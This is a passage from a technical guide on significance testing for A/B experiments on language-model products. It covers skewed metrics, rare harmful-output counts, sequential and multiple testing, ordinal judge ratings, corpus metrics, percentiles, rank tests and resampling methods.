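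For an event with a small probability p, the squared skewness is close to 1/p, so the rule requires about 355/p users per arm, who will produce about 355 events. If each arm has several hundred events, such as harmful outputs, the normal approximation is fine.

The textbook chapter recommends a smaller number, about 100 × skewness². Its calculation treats the variance as known, but a t-test estimates the variance from the same skewed data, which adds error. The figure of 355 accounts for this error, so it is safer.

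Capping extreme values sharply reduces the number of users required, because that number grows with the square of the skewness. When the Bing team capped revenue at $10 per user per week, the skewness fell from about 18 to 5, and the number of users required fell from 114,000 to under 10,000. The capped metric could also detect a change 30% smaller with the same number of users. However, it no longer measures total revenue, so it may miss the effect of a treatment that works mainly on the biggest spenders.

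### When the arms are equal

The rule applies to the mean of one arm, but an A/B test compares two means. If both arms have the same size and the same distribution, their skewness cancels and the difference between their means is distributed symmetrically. The 2014 paper therefore says that the rule gives no useful minimum for an even split. A test of token cost with 50,000 users in each arm is probably fine, even though the table gives a minimum of 142,000.

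Equal-sized arms do not make the t-test reliable when a metric depends on a few people. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen et al., 2026) studies spending on live-stream gifts at ShareChat, where the top 0.01% of users account for most of the variance. In thousands of simulated A/A tests with different shares of the platform's traffic, the test statistics followed the normal curve satisfactorily only with at least half of all traffic. With less, the false positive rate was 2–4%, below the 5% target.

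An extreme case shows why the error goes in that direction. Suppose each arm has n users and one user spends an amount x that is far more than everyone else's spending combined. The difference between the means is about x/n. That user raises the variance of their arm to about x²/n, so the standard error is also about x/n. The t statistic is then about 1 or −1, depending on the user's arm, and can't reach 1.96 however much the user spends. Such a test gives few false alarms but rarely detects real effects. With 10% of traffic, ShareChat could reliably detect only changes of at least 136% of average spending.

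ShareChat now groups users by how much they spent before the experiment, estimates the effect in each group and combines the estimates, giving the top spenders a tiny weight. At the same traffic, this cut the smallest detectable effect to about 10% but raised the false positive rate to 6.1%. Pokharna and colleagues advise against the method for features aimed at big spenders, because it gives those users so little weight.

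### Unequal arms and lopsided errors

When the new version gets only a small share of users, the skewness no longer cancels. Gong and colleagues derived how much remains. Let k be the number of treatment users divided by the number of control users, N the total, and γ and σ the skewness and standard deviation in each arm, with T for treatment and C for control. The skewness of the difference in means is

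γ_D = √((1 + k)/(Nk)) × (γ_T σ_T³ − k² γ_C σ_C³) / (kσ_C² + σ_T²)^(3/2)

If the treatment has no effect, both arms have the same γ and σ, and the formula shrinks to

γ_D = γ(1 − k)/√(Nk)

γ_D is zero when the arms are the same size, and it has the same sign as the skewness of the data when the treatment arm is smaller. Gong and colleagues show that, at the 5% level, the false positive rate in the left tail (treatment looks lower) rises by approximately 0.085 × γ_D, and the rate in the right tail (treatment looks higher) falls by the same amount.

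Suppose a metric has a skewness of 20 and the company puts 10,000 of 100,000 users in the treatment arm. Then k is 1/9 and γ_D is 20 × 0.889/√11,111, or 0.169. This shifts the false positive rate in each tail by 1.4 percentage points, from 2.5% to about 3.9% in the left tail and 1.1% in the right. The total is still 5%, so an A/A test that counts significant results without separating them by direction would not detect the problem.

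The errors lean this way because extreme users are rare. Most samples of 10,000 users contain slightly fewer of them than expected, so the sample mean and variance are both too low. The low variance makes the standard error too small, which makes t even more negative. The mean of the 90,000 control users varies much less because their proportion of extreme users is steadier.

The effect of these errors depends on the metric. If it is revenue, a new version with no real effect is more than three times as likely to look significantly worse as significantly better, and a real improvement is harder to detect. If it is token cost, the same errors make the new version look cheaper than it is. With a negatively skewed metric, false increases become more likely than false decreases. For example, if a judge passes 99% of responses from both versions and 2,000 of 20,000 users get the new one, the new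 version has about a 4% chance of a falsely significant gain and a 1% chance of a falsely significant loss.

The approximation is less accurate when the distortion is severe. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) simulated 10,000 A/A tests on a metric like nights booked at a travel site, with a skewness of 35. With 10,000 treatment and 90,000 control users, the false positive rate was 5.42% in the left tail and 0.85% in the right, while the formula above gives 5.0% and almost zero. The overall rate was also too high, at 6.3% rather than the nominal 5%. With 10,000 users in each arm, the tail rates were 2.35% and 2.30%.

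Gong and colleagues also turned the formula around to get a minimum sample size. If both arms have the same distribution and the company will accept an error of ε in each tail, the total number of users must be at least

N = (0.085 × γ(1 − k)/(ε√k))²

With a skewness of 20, a 10% treatment arm and a tolerance of 1 point, the minimum is about 203,000 users, twice as many as in the example. A second version of the formula also uses the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, and usually gives a smaller number. For the number of videos that users publish on a large platform, with a skewness of about 15 and five times as many users in treatment as in control, the first version gave a minimum of 51,094 and the second gave 35,042. For some metrics, such as the number of fans following a streamer, the minimum reaches hundreds of millions.

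A company that cannot wait for so many users can correct the p-value instead. The correction adds terms for skewness and kurtosis to the normal distribution, a method called an Edgeworth expansion. Its main term raises the probability below a value x by

φ(x) × (γ_D/6) × (2x² + 1)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at x. In the example with 10,000 treatment users, suppose t is −2.05. The normal distribution puts 2.0% below that value, for a two-sided p of 0.040. The main term adds 1.3 points, which raises p to 0.066, so the apparent drop is no longer significant. If t were 1.85, the uncorrected p would be 0.064 and the corrected one about 0.033. The correction thus removes some false alarms in the left tail and recovers some real gains in the right.

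Gong and colleagues tested the correction offline by splitting real data into groups with no true difference, 10,000 times for each sample size. In the video data, the uncorrected t-test needed about 35,000 users before the error in both tails was around 1 point. The corrected test needed 18,000. At 9,000 users, the right tail was still 1.6 points too high with the correction and 2.5 points too high without it. Small samples give poor estimates of skewness and kurtosis, so the correction is weakest where teams need it most. Estimating both from earlier experiments should help.

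An easier remedy is to compare the treatment arm with a random sample of control users of the same size. In the 10% example this raises the standard error by a third, which is a serious problem when users are scarce but a minor one on a large platform. Kohavi and colleagues (2022) recommend against large shared control groups. When a company tests two to four treatments at once, the best unequal split reduces the variance by less than 10% compared with an equal split.

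### Testing a metric with resampled A/A tests

The rules above use one or two summary numbers, and real data can misbehave in other ways. Jeunen proposes testing the t-test directly on the company's own data. The method needs no new experiment:

1. Take the logged metric for all users in a past period, during which everyone had the same product.
2. Split the users at random into two groups and run the t-test.
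3. Repeat this thousands of times and collect the p-values.
4. Compare the p-values with a uniform distribution. Since the groups never truly differ, 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on.

Jeunen measures the mismatch with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of p-values below any cutoff. Jeunen ran the test on a log of about 2 million users and 50 types of event, with 5,000 random splits for each type. The p-values looked uniform for most types. Several types failed, and some still failed after a correction for testing 50 types at once. Every split used all the users, about a million per group, so a shortage of users alone can't explain why some types failed and others passed.

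Rare and highly skewed events failed more often, but neither rarity nor skewness reliably predicted failure. Their rank correlations with the size of the gap were about 0.45 and 0.43, and some rare events passed easily while some more frequent ones did not. A team with a log of past data should therefore run the resampling test even on metrics that pass the 355 rule.

The procedure can miss two kinds of error, but both gaps are easy to fix. Its splits are even, so the skewness of the two arms cancels, and a metric that passes can still fail in a test with a 10% treatment arm. The simulation should use the split that the company plans to use. Two-sided p-values also hide imbalances between the tails, because too many false positives in one tail offset too few in the other. In the earlier example, 5,000 splits would give about 250 significant results, as they should, but roughly 195 would be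 in the left tail and 55 in the right. Counting the tails separately shows the imbalance.

For a metric that fails, Jeunen suggests the bootstrap or a permutation test. A permutation test shuffles the arm labels among the users many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. The test needs no normal approximation, but shuffling millions of users thousands of times for every metric takes a lot of computation. Jeunen also warns that the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test that people often use instead of the t-test, has a different null hypothesis, which matters for ordinal ratings.

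### Rare events and exact tests

Harmful outputs are the rare events that matter most for a language product. In *From More to Better*, a paper from a roundtable on experimentation, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) point out that rare but damaging failures can be enough to block a launch even if average quality improves. The t-test can also fail most badly on these rare events.

Suppose both versions of an assistant produce a harmful output once in 10,000 responses. A company gives the new version to 10,000 users and keeps 90,000 on the old one, with one response each. It records ten harmful outputs, all in the control arm. The treatment arm's mean and variance are both zero, so the whole standard error comes from the control arm. The t statistic is −√10, or −3.16, and p is 0.002, which is misleadingly strong evidence that the new version is safer. Because the versions are equally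 safe, each harmful output had a 90% chance of falling in the control arm, so the chance that all ten did is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

The second calculation is in effect Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of events as given and calculates the probability of each division of them between the arms if the versions did not differ. The test needs no normal approximation and works however users are split between the arms. When events are rare, it is nearly the same as treating each event as an independent flip of a coin that lands on "treatment" with probability equal to the treatment's share of users.

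The t-test and the exact test can disagree even when the arms are the same size. If each arm has 50,000 users and the company sees 9 harmful outputs in treatment and 2 in control, t is 7/√11, or 2.11, and p is 0.035. If the treatment has no effect, each of the 11 harmful outputs is equally likely to come from either arm, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 9 or more coming from treatment is then 3.3%, so the two-sided exact p-value is 0.065. This is not significant at the 5% level, although it would still be sensible to read the nine transcripts. Exact tests are conservative because counts are whole numbers, so the false positive rate can rarely be exactly 5% and is usually lower.

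Fisher's test treats the users' results as independent yes/no outcomes. If one user can trigger five harmful outputs in a row, the company should count users with at least one such output, or run a permutation test that shuffles whole users between the two systems.

If a company sees no harmful outputs in 50,000 responses, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero. The textbook chapter describes the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds four imaginary observations, two of them events, before calculating the interval. The upper limit is then about 0.95 per 10,000, so the data are compatible with a harmful output rate as high as roughly one in 10,500 responses.

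No test can make up for a shortage of events. Detecting an increase in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes about 240,000 users per arm, by the usual rule for 80% power. A nonsignificant result in a smaller test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Looking at the results early

The t-test's 5% false positive rate applies to a single analysis at a sample size chosen in advance, but people check dashboards throughout a test. If the support company tests after each fifth of its users and stops the first time p is below 0.05, a new prompt with no effect has about a 14% chance of a significant result. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance is 19%. Five uneven looks can be worse than five even ones. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 fair-coin data sets, tested each after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and rejected the true null hypothesis in 16.5% of them.

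Each look by itself has a 5% false positive rate. The looks share data, so their errors overlap, but not completely, and the chance of a false positive on at least one look is above 5%. A result that is not significant on Monday may become significant by chance on Tuesday, and the team stops there, before the result can drift back. According to Kohavi and colleagues' 2022 paper, the first A/B testing system from Optimizely, a software vendor, showed results in nearly real time, and the company advised users to stop when the result became significant.

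Sequential tests allow early stopping by using stricter limits. Ho and Thomas (2026) describe the one that the software company Atlassian uses in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*. The test builds on a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. At each look, the team compares the hypothesis that the new version has no effect with the hypothesis that it has an effect of δ, the smallest one worth acting on, in either direction.

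1. Calculate the usual t statistic from all the data so far. With large samples it is practically a z statistic, so call it z.
2. Calculate ψ, which is δ divided by the current standard error. This is the average z the team would see if the effect were exactly δ.
3. Calculate the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an effect of size δ explains the data than no effect does:

L = e^(−ψ²/2) × (e^(zψ) + e^(−zψ))/2

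4. Stop and declare a difference if L reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the intended false positive rate and β is the acceptable chance of missing an effect of size δ. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limit is 16.
5. Stop and keep the old version if L falls to β/(1 − α), which is 0.21.
6. Otherwise continue to the next look. If L is still between the limits at a maximum sample size fixed in advance, keep the old version.

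Suppose the support company takes δ as 2 points and looks after every 2,000 users per arm, with a variance of 0.23 as before.

| Users per arm | Observed gain | z | ψ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 1.98 | 1.32 | 2.9 |
| 4,000 | 2.6 points | 2.42 | 1.87 | 8.1 |
| 6,000 | 2.4 points | 2.74 | 2.28 | 19.3 |

A team relying on the ordinary p-value would have stopped at the first look, when p was 0.048. The sequential test stops at the third look, after 6,000 users per arm instead of 10,000. If the gain at the third look had been only 0.5 points, L would have been 0.15 and the company would have dropped the prompt.

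The method works because, when there is no effect, the likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The expected amount stays at $1, so the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how many games they play. Statisticians call a quantity with this kind of limit an e-value. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) describes it as a bet against the null hypothesis, which is rejected when the stake has grown to 1/α. In the 2026 coin simulation, a test of this type had a false positive rate of 3.1%, compared with 16.5% for the naive test under the same conditions.

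A limit of 16 gives a weaker guarantee than 20, with a theoretical maximum false positive rate of 6.25%, although the actual rate stayed below 5% in Ho and Thomas's main simulations. With a limit of 20, the test in the example would have continued past the third look. Both guarantees are only approximate, because the test uses estimated variances and a normal z. Ho and Thomas require at least 100 users per arm before the first look, but they warn that this does not protect against skewed outcomes, which need their own calibration. Skew is a greater problem at early looks, when the sample is smallest.

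Each look must also add independent data. Ho and Thomas count a user only after a fixed observation window, such as seven days. The support company needs the same rule because it can't know that a conversation was resolved until the customer has had time to come back. At Atlassian, the median reduction was 45.5% of the planned sample. More than three quarters of the decisions came from the lower limit, so the benefit came mostly from abandoning ideas that did not work.

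Teams that know in advance when they will look can use a group sequential design, which clinical trials have used since the 1970s. With five looks, Stuart Pocock's version replaces the usual cutoff of 1.96 with 2.41 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts at 4.56 and ends at 2.04, so it rarely stops early but loses little power. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, developed at Meta. It stops when the predicted probability of success at the planned end becomes very high or very low, and it leaves the final test unchanged. On about 2,000 past experiments, the average duration was 8.0 days, compared with 14 for the fixed design. The target false positive rate was 10%, rather than the usual 5%.

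Perini and colleagues also had to correct for users who return on several days, because one user's results on different days are correlated, just as their messages are. A design that treats the days as independent will stop the test on too little evidence.

A sequential test limits false positives but doesn't correct the estimated difference. Teams tend to stop when chance has pushed the difference up, so the 2.4 points in the example probably overstate the gain. Ho and Thomas calculate a corrected estimate for this reason. The team also has to follow the stopping rule. Perini and colleagues note that if a team ignores a signal to give up and keeps collecting data, the new version gets extra chances to win that the design did not allow for.

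### Many prompts and many metrics

Running many tests inflates false positives, just as checking the results repeatedly does. If the company tests 20 independent metrics and the new prompt affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing ten prompts against the same control has a similar effect, and it also exaggerates the winner's gain. With 10,000 users per arm and ten equally good prompts, the one that scores highest will on average look 0.7 points better than it is.

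The extra tests are not always visible. Kohavi and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a team that presented a significant gain in a business metric, although the scorecard showed a p-value far from significant. The gain was significant only with an option for removing extreme outliers switched on. The platform offered two analyses, and the team reported the more favorable one. Teams comparing language systems may be especially tempted to do the same with the judge's prompt. A team that rewrites the grading instructions until the new system wins has run one test for each draft.

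The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. Suppose the company compares five new prompts with the current one and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.21. Holm's method tests them in order, starting with the smallest.

1. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5 = 0.010. Since 0.004 is smaller, that prompt passes.
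2. Compare the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Since 0.011 is smaller, it passes too.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Since 0.020 is larger, stop here. This prompt and all those after it fail.

Two prompts pass under Holm's method, compared with four without any correction and one with Bonferroni's. Holm's method keeps the chance of one or more false positives at 5% or less, whatever the correlation between the tests. To see why, suppose that three of the five prompts have no effect. When the first of these three is tested, at least three prompts remain, so its cutoff is at most 0.05/3. Each of the three has at most a 0.05/3 chance of a p-value that low, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%.

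This protection reduces power. Testing a prompt at 0.010 instead of 0.05 requires about 49% more users to keep 80% power. When a wrong choice does little harm, such as when the company is only deciding which prompts to test further, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more suitable. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the selected prompts below 5%. In this example, its cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its own cutoff, then selects that prompt and all those with smaller p-values, which gives four prompts here.

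A company can avoid correcting for every metric on its dashboard by naming one primary metric before the test, applying the usual 5% cutoff to it and treating results on the others as tentative. Software companies can easily check those results by repeating the experiment with new users. Kohavi has said that Airbnb's search team sets its cutoff at 0.01 and repeats any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

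## Ordinal ratings, corpus scores and percentiles

The t-test compares two means, so it suits a metric only if the company wants to compare means. Judge ratings, COMET and BERTScore give each reply a number, which the company averages for each user and then across the users in each arm. Corpus BLEU, F1, perplexity and 95th-percentile latency are computed from the whole arm's data at once, so they are not averages of per-user scores. Ratings from 1 to 5 can be averaged, but statisticians disagree about whether the average is meaningful.

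### Scores that are not averages

For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU computes the fraction of the translation's sequences that also appear in the reference translation. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, reduced if the translations are shorter overall than the references. Corpus BLEU adds up the counts over all sentences before computing the fractions. The table shows two ten-word sentences, each as long as its reference.

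| | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| Sentence 2 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0.00 |
| Corpus | 16/20 | 12/18 | 9/16 | 7/14 | 0.62 |

The average of the two sentence scores is 0.50, but the corpus score is 0.62, so a t-test on sentence scores would compare the systems on a different metric from the one the team reports. In *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) address this by calculating the metric on each "evaluation unit", a set of items large enough for the metric to make sense. To compare 16 Chinese–English translation systems, they calculated BLEU on groups of 15 sentences and tested the group scores. Grouping makes each score more reliable, but the average over groups still isn't corpus BLEU, and the p-value depends on the group size.

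F1 measures how well a system finds something, such as messages that need a human agent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really need one, recall is the share of messages needing one that the system flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. It simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN missed messages. Suppose one user has 8 correct flags and 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89, and another has a single missed message, for an F1 of 0. Their average is 0.44, while the F1 for both users' messages together is 0.84. A user with no flags and no messages that need an agent has an F1 of 0/0. But F1 is one per-user total divided by another, so a team can treat it as a ratio metric and get its standard error from the delta method.

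Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so the perplexity of a corpus is generally not the average of its texts' perplexities. Two texts of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 1,000 have a joint perplexity of 100, while their average is 505. A team can compare the logarithms of perplexity instead. The logarithm is total negative log probability divided by total tokens, both summed over users, so it suits the delta method.

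Companies can rarely compute these metrics on live traffic. BLEU and BERTScore need reference texts, which live customers do not supply. ROUGE and METEOR need them too. These are also overlap scores, and Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023) used them to grade summaries in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*. Some versions of COMET need only the source text, so they are more practical for a live translator. F1 needs correct labels, which a company could buy for a random sample of users in each arm. A perplexity comparison is fair only if both models predict the same text, but the arms of an A/B test produce different conversations.

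### Percentiles

Engineers often track the 95th percentile of latency, the shortest time within which at least 95% of replies finish. Suppose that 94% of control replies take 2 seconds and 6% take 20 seconds, while 96% of treatment replies take 2 seconds and 4% take 60. The treatment lowers the 95th percentile from 20 seconds to 2 but raises the mean from 3.1 to 4.3. A t-test on latency would correctly find that the treatment is slower on average, but it does not test whether the percentile changed. The slowest 4% of replies now take a minute, which the 95th percentile does not reflect.

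Averaging each user's own 95th percentile doesn't help, since most users send too few messages to have a meaningful one. The team can instead find a confidence interval for the arm's percentile by working with shares of replies:

1. Mark each reply 1 if it is no slower than the arm's observed 95th percentile and 0 if it is slower. The share of ones is 95%.
2. Calculate the standard error of this share with the delta method, treating each user's replies as a group. With 10,000 users, ten replies each and an intra-user correlation of 0.3, it is 0.13 points, compared with 0.07 if the replies were independent.
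3. Multiply by 1.96 to get 0.26 points.
4. Sort the replies by latency and read off the times at 94.74% and 95.26%.

If those times are 11.6 and 12.4 seconds, the standard error of the percentile is about 0.8/3.92, or 0.2 seconds. The team does the same for the other arm and combines the two standard errors as in Welch's formula. A simpler option is to replace the percentile with the share of replies slower than a fixed limit, such as 10 seconds. That share is an ordinary ratio metric.

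### The Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests

An ordinal scale has an order but no fixed distances between its levels, as with "poor", "fair" and "good". For ordinal or heavily skewed data, many analysts replace the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It considers every possible pair of one control user and one treatment user. The treatment gets a point if its user scored higher and half a point for a tie. Its share of the points estimates

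θ = P(control < treatment) + ½ P(control = treatment)

where each probability is for one randomly chosen user from each arm. If θ is 0.5, neither arm tends to score higher. Software gets the same number faster by ranking all users together and comparing the arms' average ranks.

The test then calculates how much the estimate of θ would vary if both arms had the same distribution of scores. It is therefore a valid test of whether the distributions are identical, but analysts usually want to know something narrower. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, point out that the same p-value can apply to several hypotheses. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel’s instead of Mann-Whitney’s U test*, examines three of them: identical distributions, equal medians, and θ = 0.5.

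The Mann-Whitney test does not compare medians, although textbooks often present it that way. In one of Karch's examples, 40% of control patients do not improve and 60% improve slightly, while 60% of treated patients improve slightly and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median in both groups is a slight improvement, but a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse. Karch also simulated groups whose distributions had equal medians but different shapes, and the test's rejection rate approached 100% as the samples grew.

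The same thing happens with skewed metrics such as token cost, for which people most often use a rank test. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, drew two samples of 1,000 from skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations 10% apart. For one family of distributions, the Mann–Whitney test was significant in 99% of the simulations and Welch's test in 5%. The Mann–Whitney test was correct to detect a difference, since θ was 0.56 rather than 0.5, but a company comparing bills would want to know that the average bill had not changed.

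Even as a test of θ = 0.5, Mann–Whitney can give too many false positives, because its variance is right only for identical distributions. When Karch gave two normal groups the same mean but one four times the variance of the other, with one group twice as large, the false positive rate stayed near 9% at every sample size. The Brunner–Munzel test fixes this by estimating the variance from the data. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, gives the formulas, which amount to these steps:

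1. For each treatment user, calculate the share of control users who scored lower, counting ties as half. The average of these shares is the estimate of θ.
2. For each control user, calculate the share of treatment users who scored lower in the same way.
3. Calculate the sample variance of the shares within each arm, v_C and v_T. The standard error is s = √(v_C/n_C + v_T/n_T), where n_C and n_T are the numbers of users.
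4. Divide (θ − 0.5) by s and compare the result with a t distribution, which is practically normal for large arms.

Step 3 applies Welch's formula to shares instead of scores. In Karch's simulations, this test's false positive rate never exceeded 6%, while Mann–Whitney's reached 10% even in the largest samples. The two tests had similar power. Oku notes that a newer method, the C² test, is even more accurate when each group has at least 15 observations, especially at strict cutoffs such as 0.005.

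All of these tests assume that users are independent. If each user has ten rated replies, the company needs one number per user before it can rank the users. The obvious choice is the user's average rating, but the rank test was meant to avoid averaging ratings.

### When the mean and the ranks disagree

Suppose a judge rates replies from 0 to 4. Version A always scores 3. Version B scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B beats A 60% of the time, but its mean is only 2.4. If each arm has 200 users and B scores 4 for 120 of its users, the t-test significantly favors A, while the Mann-Whitney test significantly favors B.

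| Test | Quantity compared | Statistic for B against A | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Mean: 2.4 against 3 | −4.32 | A |
| Mann–Whitney | θ = 0.6 against 0.5 | 3.78 | B |
| Brunner–Munzel | θ = 0.6 against 0.5 | 2.88 | B |

All three results are significant, with p-values of 0.004 or less, and more data would only make the disagreement clearer. The two rank tests differ because Mann–Whitney's variance is too small here. If B scored 4 exactly half the time, θ would be 0.5, but the Mann–Whitney test would still be significant in about 14% of experiments.

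A company that launches B for 10,000 users gives 6,000 of them a slightly better reply (4 instead of 3) and 4,000 a much worse one (0 instead of 3). The rank tests count these changes equally, while the mean counts each fall as three times as large as each rise. B would be better on average only if the company considered the fall less than 1.5 times as important as the rise. A is the better choice for a support assistant, where 0 probably means a wrong answer, but B would be better if the scores were bets in a game where only winning the round mattered.

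θ compares the scores of different people, so it can differ from the share of users who are better off with the new version. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, who would score 2, 3 and 4 with the old prompt and 3, 4 and 1 with the new one. Two thirds of users do better with the new prompt. But if we compare every new score with every old score, counting a win as one point and a tie as half, the new prompt gets 4 of the 9 points, so θ is 0.44. The difference in means, by contrast, always equals the average of the individual effects.

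Rankings based on θ can also be circular. In an example from Oku, three versions have the scores (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each in 5 of 9 pairs. A company that launched each winner in turn would end up where it started, although all three versions have a mean of 5. For launch decisions, a difference in means is usually the better guide, and θ is more useful for describing how often one version scores higher.

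### May a company average 1–5 ratings?

The case against averaging ordinal ratings is that the numbers are only labels, and changing them can change the result. Karch shows this with 10,000 patients per group.

| | None | Slight | Substantial | Symptom-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

If the levels of improvement are coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both means are 2.5 and the t-test shows no difference. If "none" is coded as 0, the means are 2.30 and 2.35, and Welch's test gives p = 0.005 in favour of the treatment. The Mann–Whitney test shows no difference with either coding, because the order of the levels is the same in both. Karch concludes that the t-test is often inappropriate for ordinal data, even in large samples.

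One argument for averaging 1–5 ratings is that the mean has a concrete meaning. It is 1 plus the share of replies rated 2 or higher, plus the share rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 5. If the mean rises by 0.1, these four shares have risen by a total of 10 percentage points. Counting the four steps equally is a value judgment, but a launch decision needs some judgment about how much a bad reply matters. A company that thinks a 1 is disastrous can score the levels 0, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 instead, and the t-test will be just as valid.

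Rank tests don't avoid this choice, because they also give unequal weights to the steps between levels. The earlier example of judge ratings had 5% ones, 5% twos, 15% threes, 35% fours and 40% fives. If control ratings look like this, moving a treatment user from 4 to 5 raises that user's share of pairs won by 37.5 points, while moving a user from 1 to 2 raises it by 5. A rank test therefore gives 7.5 times as much weight to improving a reply from good to excellent as to improving one from terrible to bad. These weights depend on how many ratings fall at each level, not on a decision by anyone at the company.

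Researchers treat ordinal ratings inconsistently. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses Welch's test for scores from an LLM judge but the Mann–Whitney test for a sentiment rating, because it considers sentiment ordinal. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects parametric tests partly because its quality scores are ordinal, but still summarizes each model by its mean score.

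A team can check whether the choice of numbers matters by comparing the arms at every threshold. If the treatment has at least as large a share of replies as the control rated 2 or higher, 3 or higher, 4 or higher and 5, its mean will be at least as high under any increasing set of numbers. In Karch's example, the treatment has more patients with at least a slight improvement, 85% against 80%, but fewer who are symptom-free, 15% against 20%. Which arm is better then depends on which difference matters more, and the company should decide that before it sees the data. Averaging is reasonable for most launch decisions, as long as someone has chosen the numbers deliberately and the team reports the shares alongside the mean.

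### Resampling users

The bootstrap and the permutation test work for nearly any metric, including corpus BLEU and percentiles, because they recalculate the whole metric many times instead of relying on a formula for its variance. In an A/B test, the arms contain different people, so the team resamples each arm separately. The bootstrap for two independent groups goes as follows:

1. Calculate the metric in each arm and take the difference.
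2. Draw users at random from the control arm, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the arm. Keep all the messages of each user drawn, and count a user drawn twice as two users.
3. Do the same in the treatment arm.
4. Recalculate the metric in both new samples and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Sort the recorded differences. The values at 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

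If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Resampling messages instead of users would make the standard error too small, as in the message-level t-test. The same problem arises in offline evaluation. In a thesis on significance tests, Zhu uses a block bootstrap, which resamples related items together.

The bootstrap assumes that users are independent and that the sample resembles the population, including its extremes. It can't account for big spenders or harmful outputs that are missing from the sample, and it is especially unreliable with small test sets. For an ordinary mean, it gives nearly the same standard error as Welch's formula, so it isn't worth the extra computation.

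A permutation test calculates what differences would occur if the arm labels meant nothing:

1. Calculate the metric in each arm and take the difference.
2. Pool all the users and shuffle the arm labels among them, keeping each arm's size and each user's messages together.
3. Recalculate the difference with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one in either direction. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide. The result is the two-sided p-value.

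The permutation test assumes that the two arms have identical distributions under the null hypothesis. If they have equal means but different variances, it can fail in the same way as Student's test. In the earlier example of conversation times, where the smaller arm had the larger variance, shuffling the labels mixes the two variances, so about 25% of tests would again be false positives. Karch explains that dividing each difference by its own standard error before comparing, called studentization, makes a permutation test valid in large samples even when the distributions differ. The test with the raw difference is still valid for testing whether the new version has changed anything.

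Both methods take far more computation than Welch's test, which needs one pass through the data. For two arms with a million users each, 2,000 bootstrap resamples require 4 billion draws per metric. Trying every possible shuffle is infeasible, since even two groups of 100 can be shuffled in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways. A random selection is enough, and with 10,000 shuffles a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of only about 0.002. Strict cutoffs need more shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

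Teams can save much of the work by storing a few totals for each user, so that each resample adds up stored numbers instead of rescoring text. For F1, they store the three counts. For BLEU, they store the matches and totals for each sequence length, plus the lengths of the translations and references. Percentiles can't be computed from totals like these, so the calculation from sorted replies is more attractive for them.

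### What has changed since the 2018 guidance

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the long papers from a leading 2017 conference. Of 180 experimental papers, 63 reported a significance test. Of those 63, 21 did not name the test and 6 used a wrong one, for example a t-test on a metric that is not an average. The guide's decision tree recommends a parametric test such as the t-test if the distribution of the test statistic is known. If it is unknown, the guide recommends the bootstrap or a permutation test for small data sets, and a test based on signs or ranks, which takes less computation, for large ones.

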